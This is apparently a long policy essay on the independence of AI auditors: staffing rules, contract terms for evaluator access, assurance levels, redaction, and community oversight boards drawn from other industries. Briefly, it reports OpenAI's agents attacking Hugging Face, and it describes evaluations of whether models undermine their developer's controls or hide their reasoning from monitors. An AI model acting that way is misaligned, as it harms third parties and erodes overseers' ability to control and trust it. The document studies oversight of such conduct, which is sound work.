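The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the lead partner on an American company's financial audit to step down after five years. Rotation breaks up close ties between the partner and the client's managers, while the audit firm keeps what it has learned. However, each new leader needs time to understand the company. A five-year limit would also be slow to affect AI audits. In Illinois, where compulsory audits begin in 2028, it would not force a change until 2033. A two- or three-year limit would have more effect, but a nonprofit auditor with only a few people able to lead such an audit might run out of them.

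To keep accounting firms from checking their own work, the same Act limits the other services they can provide, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. Similar limits on AI auditors might lead large consulting firms to decline audits, because consulting pays better. The field would then lose some of the few organisations that can quickly assign a hundred people to a job.

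### California's AB 1405

California's AB 1405, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, contains the most detailed American rules for AI auditors' staff. From 2029, auditors will have to register with the state before checking whether an AI system's controls comply with state law.

California's AB 1405 originally had strict rules on job moves between auditors and the companies they audited. As introduced in February 2025, it barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. In April, an Assembly committee added a ban on auditing any company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The bill also barred auditors from auditing a company in which they had any financial interest apart from their fee. The employment bans were meant to "prevent possible collusion", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

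The bill stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee for almost a year from August 2025. On 25 August 2026, five days before the final votes, the Senate rewrote the staff rules. The changes are easiest to see by comparing the versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| Subject | Version of July 2025 | Law of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past job at the company | No audit within 12 months | No audit within 12 months if the job involved material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit |
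| Job talks during the audit | No express rule | Forbidden |
| Job after the audit | Forbidden for 12 months | Allowed |
| Financial interests | None allowed except the fee | None that would "reasonably be expected to impair" independence or objectivity |
| Checking one's own work | No express rule | Forbidden |

The official summary at the start of the law leaves out the surviving rule on past jobs, so someone who read only the summary would think the law is weaker than it is.

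The most important rule lost is the ban on later jobs. An auditor may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the developer during the audit, but she may start negotiating the day after it ends. The text also does not expressly forbid her from receiving an offer during the audit and leaving it unanswered, so a developer could make its interest clear during the audit and hire her soon afterwards.

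An audit firm may be unable to close this gap by itself. California law voids most contracts that stop people from working in their profession. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court struck down an Arthur Andersen contract that barred a departing tax manager from serving certain former clients for 18 months. The earlier versions of AB 1405 expressly overrode this rule, but the Senate removed the override along with the ban.

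The final rules on past jobs and job talks improve on the old bans because they clearly apply to individuals. The old bans applied to an "AI auditor", which could be a person or a corporation, so it was unclear whether they covered an ordinary employee of an audit firm. The financial test is also no longer limited to interests in the audited company, so it could cover shares in a rival. But it still refers to the auditor, and the law does not specify whether an employee's shares count as her firm's interest.

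The legislature's published analyses don't identify who asked for the change. Industry groups opposed the bill, but the analyses quote them objecting only that AI auditing is immature and that the whistleblower protections duplicate existing law. Anthropic, whose systems registered auditors may one day examine, was not on the Senate's list of supporters in mid-August but appeared on it two days after the rewrite. It may have decided to support the bill because of the amendments, or simply because it noticed that the bill was moving again.

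The state agency in charge could still tighten the rules, because the law lets it adopt further standards of independence for auditors. A 12-month ban on later jobs would be an obvious candidate, though someone would probably sue over whether an agency can override the state's protection of job mobility.

The law is also fairly permissive about other services. An auditor may sell the developer unrelated work if this would not impair its independence, but it cannot examine a control that it designed or operated for the developer. This ban is in slight tension with the auditor's duty to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each fault it finds. If the developer adopts a detailed recommendation, the auditor may be checking something close to its own design the following year.

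### Accountants and evaluators

AB 1405 lets licensed accountants follow their profession's independence rules instead of the bill's. This exemption appears to respond to the California Board of Accountancy's complaint that the bill could create overlapping regulation. In some ways the profession's rules are stricter than the bill's, because members of an audit team may not own any shares in the client. An accountant who receives a job offer from the client must also report it and leave the team until she has turned it down.

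For financial audits of listed companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act adds a one-year cooling-off rule that restricts the audit firm rather than the departing employee. If a company hires someone from its audit team as chief executive or in a senior finance job, the firm generally cannot audit that company until a year has passed.

Copying this rule for AI could backfire. If a public body assigned auditors, a developer could get rid of a strict firm by hiring the leader of its audit team. A safer rule would bar the individual from taking the job and leave the firm in place. It would also need to cover more than senior posts, because a research job at an AI developer can be attractive enough to influence an auditor.

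Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, which is closer to California's abandoned draft than to its law. Evaluators have also written standards for themselves. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks from AI models, helped develop and has adopted AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It presents the forum's principles as a way to keep its assessments independent and transparent. Such a standard can take effect years before 2029 and cover voluntary tests that AB 1405 does not reach. But evaluators who hope to work for a developer one day have a reason to write lenient rules about job moves, so an outsider should help write those rules.

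### One candidate under each rule

Suppose an engineer leaves an AI developer in April 2029. She built the filter that stops its models from answering dangerous biology questions, and she still holds $2 million of its shares. In December, an audit firm in California offers her a job on the team that will check the developer's safeguards for 2029, including the filter.

| Rule | What would happen |
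|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | She declares her old job and her shares, and joins |
| Recusal | Her colleagues examine the filter, but her shares still give her an interest in the other findings |
| California's 2025 draft, if it covered employees | She sells her shares, waits until April 2030, and cannot return to the developer for 12 months after the audit |
| AB 1405 as enacted | She waits until April 2030, probably has to sell her shares, and may negotiate a return as soon as the audit ends |
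| Accountants' code | She sells her shares and stays off the 2029 audit whenever it takes place, but may join the audit for 2030 |

The accountants' code handles her old job best because its rule depends on the period the audit covers. Under AB 1405, she could join a late-running audit in May 2030 and judge a filter she operated in early 2029. The ban on checking one's own work might prevent this, but it applies to the auditor's work for the developer, and a court could decide that this means the firm's work, not what an employee did before joining.

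The firm could still use what she knows by interviewing her as a witness. She could explain where the developer keeps its test records and which weaknesses her old team worried about, and other people would then decide whether the filter was adequate. Her confidentiality agreement with the developer might prevent her from sharing this information unless a law or the audit contract released her from it.

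If she later joins the team for 2030, a 12-month ban on returning to the developer would still be worthwhile. She could still audit its competitors that year, so she would not lose her income. The burden would be greater for a junior researcher who spent two weeks running tests, so the ban could reasonably cover only people who led the audit or helped decide its conclusions.

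## Access to the developer and the right to publish

An auditor whose staff have no ties to a developer still depends on that developer for nearly all its information. The developer has the models and records, and it employs the people who remember what happened. If it also decides which of these the auditor has access to and what the auditor may publish, it can get a mild report without paying the auditor for one.

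Suppose a developer has 1,000 records of its agents misbehaving, and ten of them reveal a serious failure. An auditor with time to read 50 records, picked at random, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten. With time to read 300, its chance rises to about 97%. But if the developer picks the records, the auditor may find none of the ten, however much time it has.

Developers usually let outsiders see non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. A developer can use these terms to influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published.

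### The terms of the contract

| Term | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and records | The developer selects them | The auditor can search for and request anything relevant, including models used only inside the company |
| Time | A few days, shortly before release | Enough time to finish before the release decision, and a right to return after major changes |
| Contact with staff | Approved employees, with a manager present | Private interviews with anyone willing to talk |
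| Confidentiality | Covers everything, including the contract itself | Covers listed secrets, and never stops the auditor from describing its access or warning a regulator |
| Review before publication | The developer must approve the report | The developer has two weeks to correct facts and point out secrets |
| Redaction | Anything the developer considers sensitive | Listed categories only, with each cut marked and an outsider to settle disputes |
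| Termination | The developer can end the work at any time | The developer can end it only for a serious breach, and the auditor may still publish what it found |

An auditor needs to search the developer's systems itself, or at least see an index of their contents, to learn which records exist. Interviews can uncover things nobody wrote down, such as a test that a manager cancelled, but an employee is unlikely to mention the test while that manager is listening. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR also asked for timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

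A long audit can come too late to affect a release. Because models change often, Brundage and colleagues want new releases and serious incidents to trigger fresh reviews. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

A developer gives up very little by letting auditors describe the limits of an audit, since this reveals no secrets. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its pilot at OpenAI. Readers who know that the evaluators never saw a certain model can discount the report accordingly, instead of mistaking a narrow audit for a thorough one.

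Letting the developer read a draft is reasonable, because auditors make mistakes and may accidentally include something useful to a hacker. But the review needs a deadline. Delaying a report for six months can be almost as effective as vetoing it, because the developer may have replaced the model by then.

A bad termination clause can undo all the other terms. If the developer can end the contract whenever it likes, it can read a damaging draft, then dismiss the auditors the next day and order them to delete their notes.

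### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An audit's level depends largely on what the auditor could see and how much it had to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor needs | What it can assess | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A limited period with a particular system, plus information the company supplies | Mainly that system | Yes; the best current work reaches it |
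| AAL-2 | More non-public information, including about the company as a whole | Risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal |
| AAL-3 | Access to the full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions left unchecked | The company's systems, decisions and risks in depth | No |
| AAL-4 | Continuous access, and checks that work even if the company lies | Whether the company has deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

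They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. Depending on the audit's level and scope, an auditor might need to see a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company divides its computing power, and records of management decisions.

Records of computing use can help an auditor check a developer's claim that it has shown the auditor every large model it has trained. At the lowest assurance level, the auditor would largely have to trust this claim. With the records, the auditor could add up the computing time used to train each declared model and look for a gap between that total and the total recorded. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would also need a way to confirm that nobody had altered the records, which is one reason that level is not yet achievable.

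The levels would help most if auditors had to print them on their reports. Otherwise, a developer could advertise an AAL-1 audit as proof that its whole company was safe. However, a developer could bargain over the label, and an auditor that wants the work might call its access AAL-2 when it was AAL-1.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records about the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI could not influence METR through a fee, but METR had no legal right of access and depended on OpenAI for the records.

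The researchers had only six days on OpenAI's premises and described their investigation as "brief". Many people in AI safety have since called for evaluators to have wider access so they can investigate such incidents thoroughly.

Their report, published in late August, was unflattering to OpenAI because it revealed the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. A company can therefore admit an evaluator voluntarily and still receive a critical report. But this was a fairly easy case, because the public already knew about the attack and refusing access would have looked terrible. A developer has much less reason to invite anyone to study an incident that only its own staff know about.

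### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood inquiry.

The researchers and OpenAI disagree about the reason for the firings. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

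Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. The three dismissed researchers wrote in a letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had received access to the inbox for earlier work and could not get the IT department to revoke it.

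OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* reports that OpenAI claimed to have found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed. OpenAI did not publicly explain what the breach was, and METR declined to comment.

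Outsiders cannot settle this from what the two sides have published. The researchers had criticised OpenAI or warned about AI in public before. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The post fits either account, since OpenAI may have lost patience with him, or it may have tolerated his criticism and dismissed him for something else. Both sides could also be partly right, because an employee can break a rule while doing useful work.

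Whoever is right, an employee who saw a colleague lose his job after working closely with METR, and who doesn't know exactly what the colleague did wrong, will probably tell the next evaluator less. The developer could reduce this fear by giving staff a written list of what they may discuss with evaluators and naming someone who can answer questions the same day. The contract could also require the developer to give the evaluator written reasons if it dismissed or moved the evaluator's main contact. The evaluator might have to keep those reasons confidential, but someone outside the developer would have seen them.

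The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. That did not happen, at least in the following weeks. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of four assessors.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to admit evaluators, and they have carried out those pledges in different ways. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

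METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover. These terms are close to the strong versions in the table of contract terms. They seem to have followed hard bargaining. Days earlier, Reuters (via NDTV) had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

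METR is so far the only evaluator with access at this level. Anthropic is creating two lower tiers:

- **Narrow investigations**, after which the evaluator needs Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- **Wider access to information**, with the right to publish without permission, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge publicly.

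METR and SecureBio have both examined Anthropic, but they were not necessarily equally free to criticise it. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review. Until then, SecureBio may depend on Anthropic both for permission to publish one report and for better access for the next.

According to NDTV, METR's own access is also limited and excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture (basic technical design) of Anthropic's models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* instead lists these as categories that Anthropic can have removed from METR's reports, so METR may see some material that it cannot publish.

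The difference matters because a model's architecture can affect its safety. Researchers can often read a model's reasoning because it writes the steps out in words. Some designs might let a model reason in internal numbers that people cannot read, and Balesni had publicly urged the industry to avoid them. An evaluator would want to know whether a developer had adopted such a design. Legal privilege could also be a problem after an incident, because companies often ask lawyers to run their internal investigations, which can make the most informative document privileged.

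Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. METR has similar day-to-day access, and UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. But METR is there because Anthropic invited it, whereas bank inspectors work for a government agency with legal powers, and a bank cannot ask them to leave because it dislikes a report. Daily contact also brings the risk that Tirole saw in long relationships, since it becomes harder to write a harsh report about people one sees every day.

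OpenAI gives its four assessors access according to "what each evaluation needs", as ITPro quotes the company. This can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of a model from partway through training.

Apollo's team will look at whether training encourages models to undermine OpenAI's controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when the company uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will carry out two assessments of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help find faults in models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. That work could make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than auditing.

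In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic. Mowshowitz understands that pledge as a promise of employee-level access, and he hopes the pilot will be a step towards that access.

He is right that the two kinds of access differ. An evaluator with employee-like access who notices something odd in a team's messages can follow it up that afternoon. An evaluator given access to answer a particular question may have to ask permission to pursue a different one, which reveals the evaluator's suspicions to the developer. Still, six people cannot examine all of a large company, and four teams with well-chosen questions might find more than one team that can look anywhere. OpenAI's approach is weakest at finding dangers that nobody anticipated when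 the parties agreed on the questions.

### What developers have reason to keep secret

Anthropic says that some of what it withholds would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to withhold the information from the public, but much weaker ones for withholding it from an auditor.

Security flaws are the easiest case. If an auditor finds a way around a model's safeguards and publishes it immediately, criminals may use it before the developer can fix it. Security researchers already give software companies a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. An AI auditor could do the same and report in the meantime that it had found a serious weakness.

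Some details are too dangerous to publish however long the delay, such as a model's explanation of a difficult step in making a biological weapon. The public can still learn that the model gave substantial help, how often it did so and whether the developer has fixed the problem. The explanation itself can go in a confidential annex for officials with the right clearance.

Trade secrets cause more trouble, because the same fact can be valuable to a competitor and essential to judging a risk. A person familiar with the evaluators' talks told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise documents that the developer will not share directly. The auditor would then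 have to trust the summary, and if the developer's own model wrote it, the auditor might be relying on the system it is meant to examine. An auditor could avoid this by choosing the model and running it on the developer's premises.

Security is the one good reason to control even what an auditor sees. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff and secrets from several frontier developers would attract spies and hackers, and it could not afford the security of a large company. METR's use of Anthropic's laptops and offices reduces the danger. But a company can usually monitor the laptops it issues, so it could see which files the evaluators opened and guess what they would report. A strong contract would let the developer's security team check for leaks but forbid it to tell managers what the evaluators had read.

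### Who gets the full report

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill still before Congress, sets fairly strong terms for adequacy assessments of the largest developers. In the version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer must give an independent verification organisation (IVO) prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer can impose only "narrowly tailored" security rules. The IVO must describe any important limit on its access in its report, and its lead assessor must certify that the report omits nothing material.

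The IVO sends the report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back the final version while arguing for changes. If new information undermines an earlier conclusion, the IVO has seven days to send a further report. The department can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check an earlier finding.

The public gets only a summary and a redacted copy, which the developer must publish within 30 days. The developer may remove details only where reasonably necessary, and it must explain what kind of material it has removed and why. But one permitted ground is protecting its "risk-prevention mechanisms", and a report on the adequacy of a developer's precautions is largely about those mechanisms, so a developer could use this ground to redact most of the interesting pages.

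Federal officials, and state attorneys general who have opted in, can ask the department to review a redaction they consider too broad. The department then has 30 days to decide and may look at the unredacted report. The IVO cannot request a review, although it is well placed to know what the developer has removed. METR has more freedom at Anthropic, because it can at least complain publicly about redactions. Journalists could not obtain the reports through a freedom-of-information request, since the bill exempts them.

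The bill is weaker on compliance audits. The auditor delivers its report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send that copy to officials. One clause gives officials access only to a redacted version on request, while another requires the developer to send the department an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication. Congress would need to settle which applies. The developer may also stop the auditor from taking notes or copying documents. That protects secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a finding if the developer later denies it.

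In Illinois, too, the developer redacts the report before it leaves the company. It must then publish a summary and the redacted report, and send the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Officials will see a reason for each redaction, but they may have no easy way to check whether a passage removed as a trade secret describes a failure.

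The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit, but might need to read it first to know whether there were grounds to sue. Illinois could fix this before the first audits in 2028 by requiring the auditor to send the full report to the attorney general, under a duty of confidentiality.

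## Local and community oversight boards

In Illinois, the public will be able to read the same redacted audit reports as the attorney general, but no member of the public will take part when officials and a developer discuss what to do about a bad one. *Tripartism* (1991), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposed adding a public interest group to the dealings between a regulator and a company, with enough power to object if the other two became too friendly.

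### A third party at the table

Regulation often works better when inspectors and companies trust each other. An inspector who visits the same factory every month can overlook a trivial breach in return for a real improvement that no rule requires. But the same familiarity makes collusion easier, as Tirole warned. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) cites a study of 96 Australian regulators. These agencies were more likely to cooperate with companies when they oversaw only a few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time, and recruited many inspectors from that industry. AI auditors will probably work under nearly all of these conditions. Rotating inspectors or tying them to a rulebook makes both capture and cooperation harder.

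Under tripartism, inspectors keep their discretion and a third group watches how they use it. The group receives all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In a factory, the union's safety representative would walk round with the inspector and could take the company to court if the inspector wrongly let it off. The group can have its own interests at stake. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that flour millers might be the best people to monitor a cosy deal that keeps wheat prices high, because they know the market and have to buy the wheat.

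They explain the benefit with a pollution example from the political scientist John Scholz:

| | Agency is flexible | Agency insists on every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 100 tons of sulphur removed; company pays $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

In a single encounter, the company saves money by evading and the agency removes more sulphur by being strict, whatever the other does. They therefore end up removing 75 tons at a cost to the company of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. If they meet repeatedly, the agency can start out flexible and become strict whenever the company evades, which gives the company a reason to cooperate.

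Capture removes that threat. In the model, a captured agency gives a weight of α to the company's interests and 1 − α to the public's. Suppose that after an evasion, a strict response is worth $1 million each to the public and the company, while a lenient one is worth nothing to the public and $5 million to the company. The agency will be lenient if

5α > 1,

so it needs to give the company's interests only a little more than a fifth of the weight. A smaller amount of sympathy can be useful, because it stops the agency from making pointless demands of a company that is already cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture", though most people would call it being reasonable.

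Public interest groups make leniency more expensive to buy, because any one of them can enforce the law on its own. If the agency and each of N groups cost L to win over, a company must spend (N + 1)L to evade the law. Suppose evasion is worth $10 million and L is $3 million. If the company only has to win over the agency, it ends up $7 million better off. With three groups as well, it would have to spend $12 million, so it would do better to obey the law.

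### Captured groups and angry ones

A company can also capture a public interest group. Appointing another body to watch the group doesn't solve the problem, because someone would then have to watch that body. Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose "contestable guardianship", in which a rival can easily replace a representative who gives in to the company. Other groups compete for the seat, members can vote out their leaders, and citizens can start a new group if all the existing ones have been captured. Having more groups also raises the chance that one of them has a leader the company can't bribe, in which case the money it spent on the others is wasted.

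Community oversight works only if ordinary members can find out what their representatives agreed to. Ayres and Braithwaite would give every member the regulator's information, which is reasonable for information about factory accidents but impossible for a model's instructions on making a biological weapon. If only two members with security clearance see the evidence, the others cannot tell whether the evidence or the company persuaded those two.

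The opposite worry is that groups will fight everything because confrontation pleases their members and donors. Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective in American states where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that weak enforcement may have caused the involvement, which Scholz measured by the number of complaints workers filed. They also argue that excluding groups makes them more extreme, since a group that only occasionally gets a chance to force a strict rule has a strong reason to take it, while a group with a permanent seat is freer to compromise.

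Ayres and Braithwaite's model mostly assumes that the groups share the law's aims, but Laffont and Tirole showed that residents, too, can sometimes gain from an overseer's silence. People in a town that depends on a company's taxes may not want bad news about the company. Ayres and Braithwaite described their case as "purely theoretical", so it helps to look at what happens on real boards.

### The oil industry's paid critics

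On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. The terminal it had left is part of the pipeline system run by Alyeska, which is owned by oil companies. Within a year Alyeska and local people had set up a citizens' committee, which described itself to a state senator as a "cooperative effort" (Regional Citizens Advisory Committee, 1990). The committee is now the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC).

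Congress gave such councils a legal basis in the Oil Pollution Act of August 1990. It noted a widespread belief that complacency in industry and government had contributed to the spill, and hoped local citizens would combat it. Its model was the Sullom Voe oil terminal in Shetland, where industry and local communities already worked together.

The Act, as set out in the U.S. Code (2015), offers two options, and the default is a council with 13 voting members. Alaska's governor appoints six from people nominated by fishing, fish-farming, Alaska Native, environmental, recreation and tourism groups, and seven local governments choose one each. Nine state and federal agencies send nonvoting representatives. Terminal and tanker owners pay up to $2 million a year, adjusted for inflation, and the approval of their oil spill plans is valid only while they pay.

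Alternatively, Alyeska can sign a contract to fund the existing citizens' group for as long as the pipeline operates. The president, or now a cabinet secretary, must certify every year that the group serves the law's goals and broadly represents the area. PWSRCAC works this way, and by about 2000 it had 18 member organisations.

Alyeska therefore pays its own critics but cannot easily punish them by withholding the money. If it broke the contract, the default rules would apply again, including the threat to its spill plans. Alyeska still has some leverage because the two sides renegotiate the amount every three years, according to PWSRCAC's *2021 Annual Report* (2021). The yearly certificate also gives the federal government a way to threaten a council it dislikes.

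The contract has another drawback for the council. Under the default rules, a joint body of industry and government must explain in writing, within five days, why it has rejected the council's advice, and federal agencies must consult the council before acting on permits. The Act treats these requirements as met when there is a contract, so PWSRCAC probably cannot insist on them. It is purely advisory, and Congress barred it from suing except over contracts. By Ayres and Braithwaite's standards, it has the weakest form of a seat at the table and no right to prosecute.

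The council does, however, hire its own experts, review spill plans and send people to watch emergency drills. Since 1993 it has tested mussels and sediment for oil pollution, with a budget of $150,460 for the 2025 financial year, according to PWSRCAC's *Long Range Planning*. In May 2026 it published a report on the previous year's drills.

The council's clearest success concerns the tugs that escort loaded tankers. The 1990 Act required two tugs for single-hulled tankers, but not for the double-hulled ships that were replacing them. The council campaigned to keep both tugs, and in 2010 Congress extended the requirement to double-hulled tankers. PWSRCAC's *Annual Report 2010-2011* (2011) describes this as by far the most significant event of the year. Others also wanted the tugs, and it is unclear what Congress would have done without the council.

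Most accounts of the council's work come from the council itself. PWSRCAC's *2018-19 Annual Report* (2019) praised the improvements brought by Alyeska's new tug and spill-response contractor. That praise could be fair or could reflect a long, friendly relationship, and an outsider would have to inspect the tugs to know which.

### French nuclear commissions and Oakland's privacy commission

France has more than 30 local information commissions for its nuclear sites. Some date from the early 1980s or earlier, but a 2006 law made them compulsory and gave them rights. The elected head of the département, the local unit of government, appoints the members. At least half are elected politicians, and the rest come from environmental associations, trade unions, business and the professions. The operator and the nuclear regulator attend but cannot vote.

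A commission can demand documents from the operator, the regulator and the state. It can also order its own studies, including measurements of what a plant releases. The commission at Fessenheim, near the German border, hired a group of scientists known for criticising official information about nuclear power to review the plant's ten-yearly inspections. The power to hire experts matters more than the formal right to information, because a local councillor needs somebody to explain which parts of a long technical document on reactor vessels are worrying.

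State and local government fund the commissions, so they don't depend on the operator for money. But many of the politicians on them represent places that depend on the plant for jobs and tax revenue. The 2006 law also allowed some commissions to receive part of the tax on nuclear installations, but for many years governments did not pay them this share. Without enough money, a commission can make little use of its right to order studies.

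Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission examines the city government. It grew out of protests in 2013 and 2014 against a plan to combine camera feeds and other data from across the city in one surveillance centre. The mayor and the eight council members each appoint one of its nine unpaid members. Members may not have a financial interest in a company that sells surveillance equipment or data.

Since 2018, a city department that wants new surveillance technology has had to write a report on the technology's likely effects and a policy for its use. The commission reviews both before the council votes. If the commission takes longer than 90 days, the department can go to the council without its advice. Departments must also report each year on how they have used the technology, and people harmed by a breach of the ordinance can sue the city.

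Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission helped bring about the city's 2019 ban on facial recognition by city departments. But the city council can reject the commission's advice, as it did in December 2025 when it approved a contract for licence-plate cameras from Flock Safety. Even so, the commission had made the council decide openly, after a public argument about the risks.

### Paying for residents' own experts

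In 1986 Congress created Technical Assistance Grants for people living near Superfund sites, the most contaminated places in the United States. Residents can apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a grant, usually up to $50,000 at first, to hire a scientist or engineer of their choice. The adviser reads the agency's studies, explains them in plain language and helps residents comment on the proposed clean-up.

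The rules bar grants to any company that may have to pay for the clean-up, and to any group that such a company set up or supports. The residents' group normally has to contribute a fifth of the project's cost, but can do so with volunteers' time.

However, the grant cannot pay for new samples or a lawsuit. If the polluter's contractor tested the wrong corner of a field, the adviser can point this out but must persuade somebody else to test the right one. The scheme is therefore more useful for understanding the official evidence than for challenging it. PWSRCAC and the French commissions, by contrast, can collect their own evidence.

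| Body | Who pays | Who picks the members | Most useful power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince William Sound council | Oil industry | Mostly member organisations | Its own research |
| French commissions | State and local government | Head of the département | Documents and independent studies |
| Oakland commission | City | Mayor and council | Review before the council votes |
| Superfund residents' group | EPA, with a contribution from the group | The residents | Hiring its own adviser |

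### New York's hiring law

New York City relied on auditors instead of a board. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain algorithms in hiring or promotion decisions to have an independent auditor check the algorithms for bias every year. The employer hires the auditor, publishes a summary of the results and tells candidates that it uses the algorithm.

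The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8, a traditional warning threshold in American discrimination law. But Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish an audit showing a very low one and keep using the tool without violating that law.

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested how much of this an applicant could see in the law's first months. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

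These numbers don't prove widespread violations, though they suggest them. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its managers give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. An outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

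The published audits were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Hiding a bad audit would be rational, because the maximum fine for not publishing is about $547,500 a year and a discrimination lawsuit based on the audit could cost far more.

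The study looked only at employers that hire Cornell University graduates or offer popular internships, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they missed any notice sent to applicants later. But the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, found similar problems in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called the law's enforcement "ineffective". When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

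The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including demonstrating the tools where appropriate and handling complaints better. Even with a perfect helpline, the complaints system would have been weak, because applicants rejected by an algorithm may never learn that one was used. The lesson for overseeing AI developers is that companies should have as little say as possible in who is covered. The revenue and spending thresholds in the FRONTIER Act are crude, but outsiders can check whether a company meets them.

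### What a local board can judge about AI

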